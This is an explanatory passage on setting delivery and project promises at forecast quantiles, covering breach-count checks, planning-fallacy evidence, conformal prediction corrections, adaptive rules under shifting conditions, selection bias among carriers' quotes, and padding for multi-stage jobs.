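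They also found that the best change varied by state. With η at 10, cutting promised times by two days was best for the country as a whole but too much for the five states with the highest breach rates, where cutting even one day made many more parcels late. A shop that sets its promises at a quantile, instead of cutting the same number of days everywhere, adjusts for this automatically if its forecast is accurate in each state.

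## Checking and correcting the forecast's upper quantile

A promise at P90 has a 10% breach rate only if 90% of jobs finish by the forecast's P90 time. When this holds over many jobs, the forecast is calibrated at that quantile. If only 82% of jobs finish in time, the organisation is promising P82 without knowing it. For the ten-day job, that means promising 15.8 days instead of 19.0.

Researchers and software usually report the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval, and that figure can be right even when the upper end is wrong. Suppose 2% of outcomes fall below an 80% interval and 18% above it, instead of 10% at each end. The interval still contains 80% of outcomes, but an organisation that promises its upper end will miss its promised times nearly twice as often as it intended.

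For the ten-day job, the faulty interval runs from 3.6 to 15.8 days and the correct one from 5.3 to 19.0. The faulty interval is 1.5 days narrower, so anyone who compared the two by coverage and width would choose the faulty one. The only way to find the fault is to count the jobs that finish after the upper end.

### Counting the breaches

An organisation that promises 200 jobs at P90 should expect 20 breaches, but the count varies by chance. If the jobs are independent and each has a 10% probability of being late, the standard deviation of the count is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2, so the count is between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. If there are 35 breaches, the forecast's P90 is almost certainly too early, and if there are five, it is almost certainly too late.

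A count inside this range is weaker evidence that the forecast is right. If the true breach rate is 18%, 200 jobs produce more than 28 breaches 92% of the time, so the check usually detects the problem, but at a true rate of 15% it does so only 62% of the time. With 20 jobs, five or more breaches would be suspicious, but a forecast with an 18% breach rate produces that many only 28% of the time. To measure a breach rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, an organisation needs about 860 jobs.

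Higher quantiles are harder to check because breaches are rarer. At P99, a correct forecast should produce two breaches in 200 jobs on average, and there is a 13% chance of none.

The count of breaches is also less informative when jobs run late for the same reason. Suppose the 200 jobs are parcels that travel in 20 vans, and the ten parcels in each van are either all late or all on time. There are then only 20 independent outcomes, and anything from 0 to 40 breaches would be unremarkable.

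Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, a set of studies of software estimates, used a measure that helps when jobs are too few for a useful count of breaches. It gives the position of each outcome relative to the interval:

(actual − midpoint of the interval) / (upper end − lower end).

An outcome's position is −0.5 at the lower end of the interval, 0 at the midpoint and 0.5 at the upper end. In the example, the intervals contain the right share of outcomes, but the median position is 0.3, so the estimates are too optimistic.

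For durations, even a median position of zero can mean that the interval's upper end is too early. The correct 90% interval for the ten-day job is 4.4 to 22.8 days, and its midpoint is 13.6. The median job takes 10 days, so the median position should be about −0.2 rather than zero.

### Dates that people are sure they can meet

People's own upper limits often fail this check badly. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students near the end of an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

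| Date the students gave | Average prediction | Finished by that date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Their worst-case dates were therefore close to the median completion dates, and a supervisor who promised those dates would have missed about half of them.

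The phrase "as poorly as it possibly could" doesn't correspond to a clear probability, so a clearer test is to ask for a date with a stated probability. The online essay *Planning Fallacy* reports that the same researchers asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third, so 55% missed a date that only 1% should have missed. The essay is a second-hand source, but this result agrees well with the thesis study.

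Buehler and colleagues also asked students how certain they were of meeting their best guesses. In one study, students were 74% certain on average that they would finish an academic project on time, and 37% did. In another, they were 84% certain and 44% did. Telling students that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results made no difference.

Software estimates show the same overconfidence. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Connolly and Dean, in which student programmers gave ranges for the effort that small tasks would take. The ranges should have contained the actual effort 98% of the time but did so only 60%. Training in setting the minimum and maximum raised this to about 70%. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the middle of the range, the original ranges needed to be 2.8 times as wide to reach 98%, and those given after training 2.2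 times as wide.

Those were students working on tasks of less than a week, so Jørgensen and colleagues examined larger projects. Three were industrial projects, with 49 activities between them, and 13 were student projects that each lasted about three months. The intervals were again much too narrow. The industrial teams had not stated a probability, only that effort outside the range should be very unlikely, so we can't measure exactly how far off their intervals were.

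The researchers looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30% had minimum and maximum estimates for individual activities, and only three of those had recorded the actual effort in a way that allowed a comparison. Estimators who never see how often the actual effort exceeds their maximum have little chance to learn that it is too low.

People also tend to ignore the evidence they have. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how the project would go, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 7% were about past experience. In a later experiment, the researchers told some students to connect relevant past experience with their predictions, and those students' predictions were not overly optimistic.

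The students' predictions were still useful, because those who predicted a later date for their thesis tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between best guesses and actual times. An organisation with estimators like these should keep asking them for estimates and use past errors to work out how much time to add.

### How often models' intervals are right

Statistical models can also give intervals that are too narrow. Ye and colleagues compared several methods on the retail parcel records described earlier, including a classifier that gives a probability for each possible number of days early or late, a quantile forest, and conformal methods, which set the interval from the forecast's past errors.

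| Method | Outcomes inside 80% interval | Average width of 80% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, uncalibrated | 42.7% | 2.04 days | 76.8% |
| Classifier, recalibrated on past orders | 65.8% | 2.31 days | 93.5% |
| Quantile forest | 87.6% | 1.84 days | 96.5% |
| Conformal method | 81.7% | 2.13 days | 95.3% |

The table probably overstates how overconfident the uncalibrated classifier was. It shows the classifier's 80% intervals missing more than half of the outcomes, which would make them useless for promises, but the classifier's most probable day was exactly right for 58.5% of orders. An interval from P10 to P90, with both end days included, contains every day with a probability above 10%, so it should nearly always have contained the most probable day. Part of the shortfall must therefore come from how the researchers turned probabilities for whole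 days into intervals.

Counting in whole days also complicates the comparison of widths. An interval from Monday to Wednesday is two days wide but contains three delivery days. If the quantile forest's limits fall on whole days, as they do when a forest takes its quantiles directly from past outcomes, its 80% intervals contain about 2.8 delivery days on average. The conformal limits can fall between days, and those intervals contain about 2.1. This would explain how the forest's intervals could be narrower but contain more outcomes.

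A promise uses a single quantile, so the most relevant result is how closely each quantile's observed coverage matches its stated coverage. Ye and colleagues measured this gap at each of the nine quantiles from P10 to P90. It averaged 3.5 percentage points for one conformal method and 31 for the quantile forest. However, they counted an outcome as covered only if it was strictly below the quantile, so a parcel that arrived on the forecast day was a miss. A parcel that arrives on its promised day is on time, so the 31-point gap probably makes the forest look much worse than it would be at setting promises.

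When a shop promises whole days, the expected breach rate at P90 can be below 10%. If 85% of orders like a new one arrive by Wednesday and 97% by Thursday, P90 is Thursday and the expected breach rate is 3%. To check a batch of such promises, the shop should add up each order's forecast probability of a breach and compare the total with the number of late orders.

The quantiles of other models have come closer to their stated coverage. In *Estimating Task Completion Times for Network Rollouts*, Natchiappan, Vasudevan and Muthukumar (2022) forecast how long telecoms construction projects take to get from one milestone to another. They used the 5th and 95th percentiles as limits, and 88.7% of the actual times fell between them, against an intended 90%. The other 11.3% could have been mostly above the upper limit, so this result does not show that the upper limit was right. They also removed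 projects with extreme completion times, even though some long times were genuine delays. In practice, such delays would mean missed promises, so the limits would probably hold less often.

### Correcting the forecast with its own past errors

An organisation can use the errors in its past forecasts to correct the next one, without knowing what caused them. Split conformal prediction does this by splitting past jobs into one set for building the forecast and another for measuring its errors. To set a promise at P90 with 99 jobs in the second set, the organisation takes four steps, adapted from *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting*.

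1. Hold out 99 past jobs and build the forecasting model without them.
2. Use the model to predict each held-out job's duration, and subtract the prediction from the actual duration.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Add the 90th smallest error to the forecast for the next job, and promise the result.

With nine held-out jobs, the method adds the largest error to the forecast. If the errors are −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8 days, and the forecast for the next job is 12 days, the promise is 12 + 8 = 20 days.

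The guarantee requires the held-out jobs and the next job to be exchangeable, meaning that their errors are equally likely to occur in any order. Knowing which job came last therefore doesn't help predict the size of its error. Independent jobs from the same distribution are exchangeable.

If the 100 errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the next job's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The job finishes by its promised time if its error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens exactly when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

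This argument does not depend on durations being lognormal or on the model being accurate. If the model always predicts ten days too few, every error is ten days larger, so the correction also grows by ten days and cancels the bias. If the model's errors are widely scattered, the same 90% guarantee holds, but the promised times have to be longer.

The held-out jobs must not be the ones used to build the model. The model fits those jobs better than new ones, so its errors on them are too small, and promised times based on those errors would be too short.

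With *n* held-out jobs and a target probability *p*, the method uses the error with rank *p* × (*n* + 1), rounded up. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) gives an equivalent rule. Using *n* + 1 instead of *n* includes the new job in the ranking. Because the rank cannot be higher than *n*, the organisation needs at least nine held-out jobs for P90, 19 for P95 and 99 for P99.

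A firm can use the same list of errors to set promised times at other quantiles. If its costs favor P80, for example, it can use the 80th smallest of 99 errors without building another model.

Errors in days work best for jobs of similar length. If jobs last anywhere from a week to a year, the organisation can instead divide each actual duration by its forecast and sort the ratios. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.6, the organisation promises 16 days for a job with a forecast of 10 days and 160 days for one with a forecast of 100. The ranking argument also applies to ratios.

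The predictions can also come from a person. A project manager with 99 past estimates and the actual times can correct the next estimate without a statistical model. But if the manager starts adding extra time because of the correction, the new estimates are no longer comparable with the old ones, and the organisation adds the margin twice. The organisation should keep asking for the same kind of best guess and add the margin afterwards.

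### How far the correction can be off

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 past jobs that the organisation might have had. The organisation has only one set, and the 90th smallest error in that set may be too low or too high. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla point out that the coverage from any particular set is random.

If durations are continuous and jobs are independent, this coverage follows a beta distribution. With 99 jobs, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 3 percentage points. The table shows how the variation shrinks with more jobs.

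| Held-out jobs | Error to add | Standard deviation of coverage | Breach rate in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest | 9.0 points | 0.3% to 34% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points | 5% to 17% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points | 8% to 12% |

With 99 jobs, a little under half of organisations would have a breach rate above 10%, and about 6% would have one above 15%. Nine jobs are enough for the guarantee to hold on average, but a particular organisation can learn very little from them about its own breach rate.

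The range of 12 to 28 breaches in the next 200 jobs applies only if the true breach rate is exactly 10%. When the forecast has been corrected with 99 past jobs, the true rate is uncertain, so the range widens to about 8 to 36. If 32 jobs are late, the current promised times are probably too short, but the organisation need not conclude that the method has failed or that conditions have changed. It can add the 200 new errors to the original 99 and calculate a better correction.

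An organisation that wants more certainty can use a higher rank, which ensures that coverage will be at least 90% with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With 99 jobs, it requires the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th. If the forecast is the ten-day job's median, the typical promise rises from about 19.0 days to 21.8. With 999 jobs, the same guarantee requires the 912th smallest error, and the typical promise is about 19.7 days, roughly two days shorter than with 99 jobs.

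Recalculating the correction after every job creates another risk if someone looks at the results to decide when to stop. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla simulated 100 streams of 100,000 outcomes and recorded the lowest coverage the method reached in each stream. With a 90% target, the lowest coverage averaged 83.8%. A manager who keeps updating until the promises look attractively short, then fixes the correction, is likely to stop at one of these low points. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla's alternative uses a more cautious rank at each update, and its lowest coverage averaged 89.0%. Choosing the stopping date in advance also avoids the problem.

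### Starting from a quantile for each job

Adding the same margin to every forecast works poorly when some jobs are more predictable than others. Suppose all of a firm's jobs have a median duration of 10 days, but half have a log standard deviation of 0.2 and half 0.5. If the firm forecasts the median and has plenty of past jobs, the correction sets every promise at 15.6 days. The firm then breaches 10% of its promises overall, but 1% for the predictable jobs and 19% for the unpredictable ones.

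Conformalised quantile regression starts from a model that already forecasts a quantile for each job. To correct P90, the firm subtracts the model's P90 from the actual duration of each held-out job. With 99 held-out jobs, it then adds the 90th smallest difference to the model's P90 for the next job.

In the example, suppose the model gives a P90 of 11.9 days for predictable jobs and 18.0 for unpredictable ones. Both are about a day too early, so 16% of all jobs would be late. Among held-out jobs, 90% finish no more than one day after the model's P90, so the correction is one day. The promises become 12.9 and 19.0 days, and 10% of each kind of job are late. If the model's P90 were too late, the correction would be negative and would shorten the promises.

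This works so well here because the model was wrong by the same amount for both kinds of job. When the P90 is too early for some jobs and too late for others, a single correction can bring the overall breach rate to 10% but cannot fix the P90 for both groups.

The standard version of the method corrects both ends of an interval at once. In *Uncertainty-Aware Delivery Delay Duration Prediction via Multi-Task Deep Learning*, Faulkner, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2026) describe it for 80% intervals. Each held-out shipment gets the score

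max(lower end − actual, actual − upper end),

which is positive if the outcome falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. The method takes the 80% quantile of these scores, subtracts it from the lower end and adds it to the upper end.

This correction would not fix the faulty interval from 3.6 to 15.8 days. Since 80% of outcomes already fall inside it, the 80% quantile of the scores is zero, so neither end moves and 18% of outcomes still exceed the upper end. An organisation setting a promised time should therefore correct the upper quantile separately, using only the errors measured from that quantile.

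Faulkner and colleagues tested the two-sided correction on more than 10 million shipment records from four origins. Before correction, most models' 80% intervals contained more than 70% of outcomes, but some contained far fewer. The correction improved the coverage of the researchers' own model. They do not claim the theoretical guarantee, because conditions change over time, so later shipments are not exchangeable with earlier ones. They sorted the shipments by planned arrival and tested the corrected intervals on the last tenth, which is also how a firm should test its own promises.

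Their procedure also breaks exchangeability because it groups the held-out shipments by whether they were actually on time or delayed, then calculates a separate correction for each group. A new shipment's outcome isn't known yet, so the firm has to choose a correction based on the model's prediction. Some shipments predicted to be on time will be delayed, but the on-time correction was calculated without any errors from delayed shipments. Grouping the held-out shipments by predicted status would remove this mismatch, because the firm can group a new shipment the same way before promising a time.

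## Why a rule that is right on average can fail for particular jobs

A firm that breaches 10% of its P90 promises overall may breach almost none for one kind of job and a quarter for another. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. If the under-25s are 4% of patients, the doctor can reach 95% overall by being right for 99% of the rest.

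Marginal coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within the prediction interval across all cases. Conditional coverage is the same share among cases with given features, such as patients of a certain age or parcels on a certain route. Customers care about conditional coverage because early deliveries to other cities do not help them when their own parcel is late.

Myntra's 2021 results show how far a rule's performance on particular jobs can differ from its average performance. V and colleagues reported breach rates for shipping promises on two routes and around a December sale. The route figures come from one quantile-regression model, and the sale figures come from a separate model built for such events.

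| Myntra shipping promises | Late |
|---|---|
| Delhi to Gurugram (short route) | 0.43% |
| Delhi to Kolkata (long route) | 5.28% |
| All routes, ordinary days | 4.68% |
| Sale days | 7.86% |
| Days just after the sale | 4.82% |

The breach rate was twelve times as high on the long route as on the short one. Part of this gap arises because the retailer promises whole days, so it cannot shorten a very short promise by a few hours to bring the breach rate up to its target. Customers who ordered during the sale were 63% more likely to receive a late parcel than those who ordered in the days after it. This difference is harder to dismiss, and customers could not have learned of it from an overall breach rate.

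### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, each job's interval would have a 90% chance of containing its duration, given everything the organisation knows about the job. When job features vary continuously, no method can guarantee this with intervals of finite average length unless it makes assumptions about how durations depend on those features. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in 2014, and Barber and colleagues restate the result.

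*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof that also applies to promised times. Suppose a firm has records of 99 past jobs, none weighing exactly 41.7 kilograms, and must promise a time for a job of that weight. It wants a method guaranteed to keep at least 90% of its promises at every exact weight, whatever mix of jobs it receives. Suppose also that there is a second world, identical except that one job in a million weighs exactly 41.7 kilograms and takes 1,000 days. The firm's 99 records would almost certainly be the same in both worlds, so its method would give the same promise. In the second world, the guarantee requires the method to promise at least 1,000 days for this weight at least 90% of the time. The method must therefore promise at least 1,000 days almost as often in the first world, where such jobs may take a week.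 The same argument works for a million days or any other number, so no finite promise is long enough.

A weaker guarantee would cover 90% of jobs in every group that contains at least a tenth of all jobs. A crude way to achieve this is to promise P99 to everyone. Only 1% of all jobs are then late, so even if they all belonged to one such group, at most 10% of that group would be late. For the ten-day job, this means promising 32.0 days instead of 19.0. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better on average interval length if the guarantee must hold for every possible group and every distribution.

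Both results are less limiting in practice because they concern guarantees that must hold even for groups nobody would think of and for jumps in duration that seldom occur. If similar jobs have similar durations, a quantile forecast can approach 90% coverage for each job as the organisation collects more records, though this relies on the assumption and is not guaranteed. The organisation can also guarantee coverage for a limited number of groups that it names in advance.

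### Different kinds of job

The organisation can get the same coverage in each group by calibrating each one separately. Conformal calibration adds an upper quantile of past errors to the forecast, and for a parcel to Kolkata, that quantile comes only from errors on past parcels to Kolkata. If jobs within a group are exchangeable and the organisation chose the groups without looking at the held-out errors, then on average at least 90% of jobs in every group will finish on time.

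Setting separate promises for different kinds of job can cut costs considerably even when the overall breach rate is already right. In the earlier example, a firm had equal numbers of predictable and unpredictable ten-day jobs, and a single promise of 15.6 days made 1% of the predictable jobs and 19% of the unpredictable ones late. If a late day costs nine times as much as an early one, that promise costs 16% more on average than separate P90s of 12.9 and 19.0 days. The separate promises average 15.9 days, only slightly longer than the single one.

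In an experiment from *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024), using one correction for all cases left coverage too low in groups with variable outcomes and too high in the others. Two methods that corrected for the groups came close to the target coverage in all 20 groups, and one of them produced intervals about as long, on average, as those from the single correction.

Splitting past jobs into groups leaves fewer in each, so each group's coverage varies more. Splitting 999 held-out jobs into ten equal groups raises the standard deviation of P90's coverage from 0.9 percentage points to about 3 in each group. The firm would need about 10,000 held-out jobs to bring every group back to 0.9 points. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method whose error in group coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of cases per group. This is the best possible rate,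 so the need for more data is unavoidable, and halving the error takes four times as many jobs.

Whether to calibrate a group separately depends on how wrong the pooled promise is for it and how many past jobs it has. If the pooled breach rate is nine points too high, as for the unpredictable jobs above, separate calibration has a smaller typical error with as few as ten past jobs. If the rate is only one point too high, the group needs about 900 past jobs before separate calibration is an improvement. Ye and colleagues found the same trade-off in a bound on the cost of fulfilment decisions, where grouping reduces the mismatch between past orders and the current one but increases sampling error. In their simulations, they used fewer groups whenever a carrier's group would have had under 20 past orders. That is a low minimum for setting promises, because the coverage of a P90 estimated from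 20 orders has a standard deviation of about six points.

Groups can also overlap. A parcel ordered for Kolkata during a sale belongs to both the Kolkata group and the sale group, but the simple method requires each job to be in only one. The firm could make a group for every combination of route and season, but many of these would be almost empty, and an empty group gets an infinitely long promise. Barber and colleagues instead calculate the margin for each of a job's groups and use the largest. According to *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), this is slow to compute and often far too cautious. The paper builds on another approach, which fits one quantile regression with a term for each group. That regression is more practical for a firm with a few important routes and seasons.

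### Conditions that change over time

Sales are hard to calibrate for because they produce many parcels but few independent events. Myntra had only a couple of large sales a year, and between them it opened, merged and closed delivery centres. Thousands of parcels from the last sale reflect the same crowded hubs, so they provide little evidence of how the next sale might differ. V and colleagues therefore also gave their model the planned order volumes and delivery capacity for the coming sale, so the promised times depended on how accurate those plans were.

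When nobody can foresee a change, the organisation can adjust the quantile in response to recent breaches. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a simple rule for this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. For promises with a target breach rate of 10%, the rule has four steps.

1. Start with a working breach rate α of 10%.
2. Add the (1 − α) quantile of recent errors to the forecast for the next job, and promise the result.
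3. If the job is late, lower α by γ × 0.9. If it is on time, raise α by γ × 0.1.
4. Repeat with the new α.

The step size γ sets how much each late or on-time job changes the next promise. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, so one late job lowers α from 10% to 9.55%, and nine on-time jobs raise it back to 10%. For the ten-day job, the lower α lengthens the next promise from 19.0 days to 19.2.

This rule keeps the long-run breach rate at 10% however the durations change. After *T* jobs,

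α = 0.1 + γ × (*T*/10 − number of late jobs).

If α falls below zero, the rule promises an infinite time. No job can breach such a promise, so α rises again and never falls below −γ. Putting −γ into the equation shows that the number of breaches can exceed *T*/10 by at most (0.1 + γ)/γ. With γ = 0.005 that is 21 jobs, so a firm with 1,000 jobs has at most 121 breaches. The protection against overly long promises is much weaker, because the same reasoning allows the number of breaches to fall up to 181 below *T*/10.

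A larger γ makes the rule react faster, but the promises become erratic. At γ = 0.05, two late jobs in a row lower α to 1% and lengthen the ten-day job's promise from 19.0 to 32.0 days. After a third, the rule no longer gives a finite time to promise. The best γ depends on how quickly conditions change, which the firm seldom knows. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version of the rule that adapts without this knowledge.

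Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive rule on the volatility of share prices, using errors from the previous 1,250 trading days. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed quantile failed to cover the extreme volatility of the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule kept coverage over two-year windows close to 90%. They chose the four shares in their main chart because the fixed quantile had clearly failed on those shares, but the adaptive rule also performed well on the other eight they examined.

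Share prices give feedback every day, but a firm that promises a job in 19 days doesn't learn of a breach until day 19. If a sale lasts five days and parcels take a week, the retailer makes all its sale promises before the first one falls due. The adaptive rule would then lengthen promises after the sale, when conditions are already returning to normal. It is better suited to slow changes, such as a carrier's service getting worse over several months. The guarantee is also an average over time, so a firm can meet it even if 20% of jobs are late in busy weeks and 5% in quiet ones.

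A method can also maintain coverage by setting promised times too late to be useful. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, forecast deadlines for resolving issues in the Apache and Mozilla issue trackers, using ordinary conformal methods without the adaptive rule. Stucke built the forecasts on the oldest 40% of the records, calibrated them on the next 30% and tested them on the rest. The deadlines covered 93.4% of the Apache issues and 93.7% of the Mozilla ones, against a target of 90%. When Stucke repeated the test from different starting dates, coverage averaged 92.2% and never fell below 89.6%, but in one of these tests the upper bound was 5,223 days, more than 14 years.

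The Apache projects were hard to forecast by any method. The mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median, and about 94% of issues joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as the team completed it. Simpler baselines, such as the past quantile for similar issues, scored better than every conformal method when Stucke counted both missed and overlong deadlines. Stucke recommends reporting the width of the bounds alongside their coverage and treating a sudden widening as a possible sign that the work has changed. A manager who sees a 14-year deadline should look for the cause in the queue rather than publish the date.

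### Choosing the shortest quote

Even when each quote is right on average, the quotes an organisation acts on may be biased. Suppose a shop can use either of two equally fast carriers, whose delivery times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 days. The true P90 is the same for both, but the shop's quote for each carrier is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 day. If the shop tosses a coin to choose the carrier, 13% of its promises fail, rather than the 10% expected with the true P90, because a quote that is a day too short causes more breaches than a quote that is a day too long prevents.

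If the shop always takes the carrier with the shorter quote, it misses 18% of its promised times. The carriers are equally fast, so the quotes differ only because of errors, and the shorter one is on average 0.56 days below the true P90. The shop therefore misses more promises without getting faster delivery.

| Equally fast carriers | Breach rate with the shortest quote | The same, if each carrier's quotes are calibrated |
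|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 14% |
| 5 | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 31% | 26% |

The last column shows that calibrating each carrier's quotes beforehand is not enough. Only 10% of each carrier's quotes are too short, but 14% of the promises made to customers fail. A marketplace that ranks sellers by promised date has the same problem, because buyers tend to pick the sellers whose forecasts are too optimistic.

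When carriers really differ in speed, choosing the shorter quote also makes deliveries faster, so the shop should keep doing so and correct the promise afterwards by calibrating on the errors of the quotes it used. With two calibrated carriers, adding about half a day to the chosen quote restores the 10% breach rate. The shop already has the right data, because its records contain delivery times only for the carriers it chose. If it changes how it chooses, those records no longer match the new choices, and it has to recalibrate on new ones. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops a general conformal method for making coverage hold for the cases that a given rule selects.

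Even after this correction, the rate is an average over good and bad choices. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes a related problem in estimating the value of an apparent winner. Its 90% intervals, widened to allow for the selection, covered the true value more than 90% of the time overall, but less than 90% of the time in the simulated datasets where the wrong candidate had won.

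Selecting a forecasting model causes the same bias on a smaller scale. If an analyst tries several models on the held-out jobs, picks the one with the shortest intervals and calibrates it on the same jobs, the guarantee no longer holds. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction based on how stable the choice is. The simpler remedy is to choose the model on one set of past jobs and calibrate it on another, but this leaves fewer jobs for each step (*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, 2024).

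### A calibrated forecast can still lead to costly choices

Coverage may also be the wrong target. Ye and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated forecast that is expensive to follow. A retailer has two warehouses. Half of its orders would arrive on time from warehouse A and a day late from warehouse B, and the other half would arrive on time from B and a day late from A. The forecast gives every order a 50% chance of being late from either warehouse. This is exactly right over many orders, but it doesn't help the retailer choose a warehouse for each one, so about half the orders would arrive late when all of them could have been on time.

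Suppose shipping from warehouse B costs $2 more than shipping from warehouse A, and a late order costs $40. The forecast gives both warehouses the same chance of being late, so the retailer always ships from A. Half of its orders are late, at an average cost of $20 per order. A retailer that knew which orders would be late from A would ship only those from B. It would pay the extra $2 on half its orders and have none late, at an average cost of $1 per order. The loss from not knowing is half the difference between the late penalty and the extra shipping charge, so it grows without limit as the penalty rises, even though the forecast remains perfectly calibrated.

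Recalibration cannot help, because the stated probabilities are already correct. Grouping orders by predicted delay does not help either, since every order has the same prediction. The retailer needs information that separates the two kinds of order, such as the destination. It should therefore compare forecasts by the average cost of the decisions they lead to, or by pinball loss when the decision is a promised time, and then check the coverage of the forecast that performs best.

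In their JD.com simulation, Ye and colleagues made that comparison by giving the same optimiser different information about the same orders.

| Information used to choose | Late orders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, recalibrated on past orders | 3.9% | $802,000 |
| Conformal, errors from similar predictions | 4.0% | $805,000 |
| Conformal, errors from all past orders | 4.1% | $808,000 |
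| Original forecast | 5.7% | $863,000 |
| Shipping cost only | 9.8% | $929,000 |
| Past outcomes, not matched to the order | 11.3% | $1,007,000 |

The three best forecasts cut late deliveries from 5.7% to about 4%. The bottom row is closest to the two-warehouse example. Its optimiser used real past deliveries and demand but did not adjust them to the order in hand, and it did worse than ignoring delivery times and picking the cheapest shipping. The classifier in the top row led to a slightly lower cost, although the same kind of classifier seemed to have much worse coverage than the conformal methods on the other retailer's parcel records. The datasets differ, so this is only a hint that better coverage does not always lead to better decisions.

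A simulation can rank these methods, but it cannot show what JD.com would have saved. The researchers generated the delivery times from a statistical model, including times for warehouses and carriers that JD.com had not used for those orders. If the model is wrong about those unused options, the optimiser will tend to pick the ones that look better than they are. The simulation also covers peak-hour orders from only six days in March 2018, and its error margins reflect the randomness of simulated deliveries on those days, not variation from week to week.

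The size of the saving also depends on the assumed penalties of $40 for each day an item was late and $0.20 for each day it was early. These imply a critical ratio of 99.5%, far higher than most of the promises discussed so far would justify. A retailer with a lower penalty for lateness would save less by avoiding the same late orders.

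## Promises for work made of several stages

The critical ratio gives the cheapest promise only if the organisation can judge each job by itself, but many promises cover a chain of jobs. A firm that promises a finished kitchen has to design it, build the cabinets, deliver them and fit them. If the firm promises the sum of the P90s for these four stages, the promised time is usually later than the P90 for the whole kitchen.

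Suppose each of a job's four stages takes 5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2 days, and the durations are normal and independent. The P90 of each stage is 5 + 1.28 × 2 = 7.6 days, and the four P90s add up to 30.3 days. The whole job takes 20 days on average. The variances of independent durations add, so its standard deviation is √(4 × 2²) = 4 days, and its P90 is 20 + 1.28 × 4 = 25.1 days. A firm that promises 30.3 days keeps 99.5% of its promises, but quotes five days more than it needs to keep 90% of them.

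The P90 of the whole job is earlier than the sum of the stages' P90s because stages that run long are partly offset by stages that run short. The offset is smaller if the same problem, such as a faulty design or a short-staffed crew, slows several stages at once. For four stages that each have a standard deviation of 2 days, with correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √(4 + 12ρ) days.

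| Correlation between stages | P90 of the whole job | Breach rate at 25.1 days | Breach rate at 30.3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1 days | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 26.5 days | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 28.1 days | 21% | 5% |
| 1 | 30.3 days | 26% | 10% |

Adding up the stages' P90s gives the right promised time only when the stages are perfectly correlated; otherwise the promise is too late. A firm that wrongly assumes the stages are independent promises too early, and at a correlation of 0.5 it breaks twice as many promises as it intended.

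Adding the stages' upper quantiles can also give too early a date if long delays are rare. Suppose each of four independent stages takes 5 days, except for a 5% chance of a 30-day delay. The P90 of each stage is 5 days, so the sum is 20 days. But the chance of at least one delay is 19%, and the P90 of the whole job is 50 days.

Adding the best guesses for each stage also usually gives too early a date. If a job has four independent stages, each like the lognormal ten-day job, the medians add up to 40 days, but the whole job takes longer than that about 64% of the time. The modes add up to 31 days, which the job exceeds about 90% of the time. Only means can be added safely, because they sum to the mean of the whole job however the stages are correlated.

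### Padding and milestones

If the kitchen firm schedules every stage at its P90, it adds 10.3 days of padding to the average duration. If it pools the padding in one buffer after the last stage, it needs 5.1 days for the same 90% reliability, provided the stages are independent. The advantage grows with the number of stages, because the total of the separate buffers grows in proportion to the number of stages, while the pooled buffer grows with the square root of that number. For 16 such stages, the separate buffers total 41 days and the pooled buffer is 10.3 days.

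Pooling works only if each stage can start as soon as the previous one ends. If the fitters and everyone else have fixed bookings and cannot come early, time saved in one stage is lost, but an overrun still delays the next. With 7.6 days booked for each stage, the firm misses its 30.3-day promise about 12% of the time. Without waits between stages, it could promise 25.1 days and miss slightly less often.

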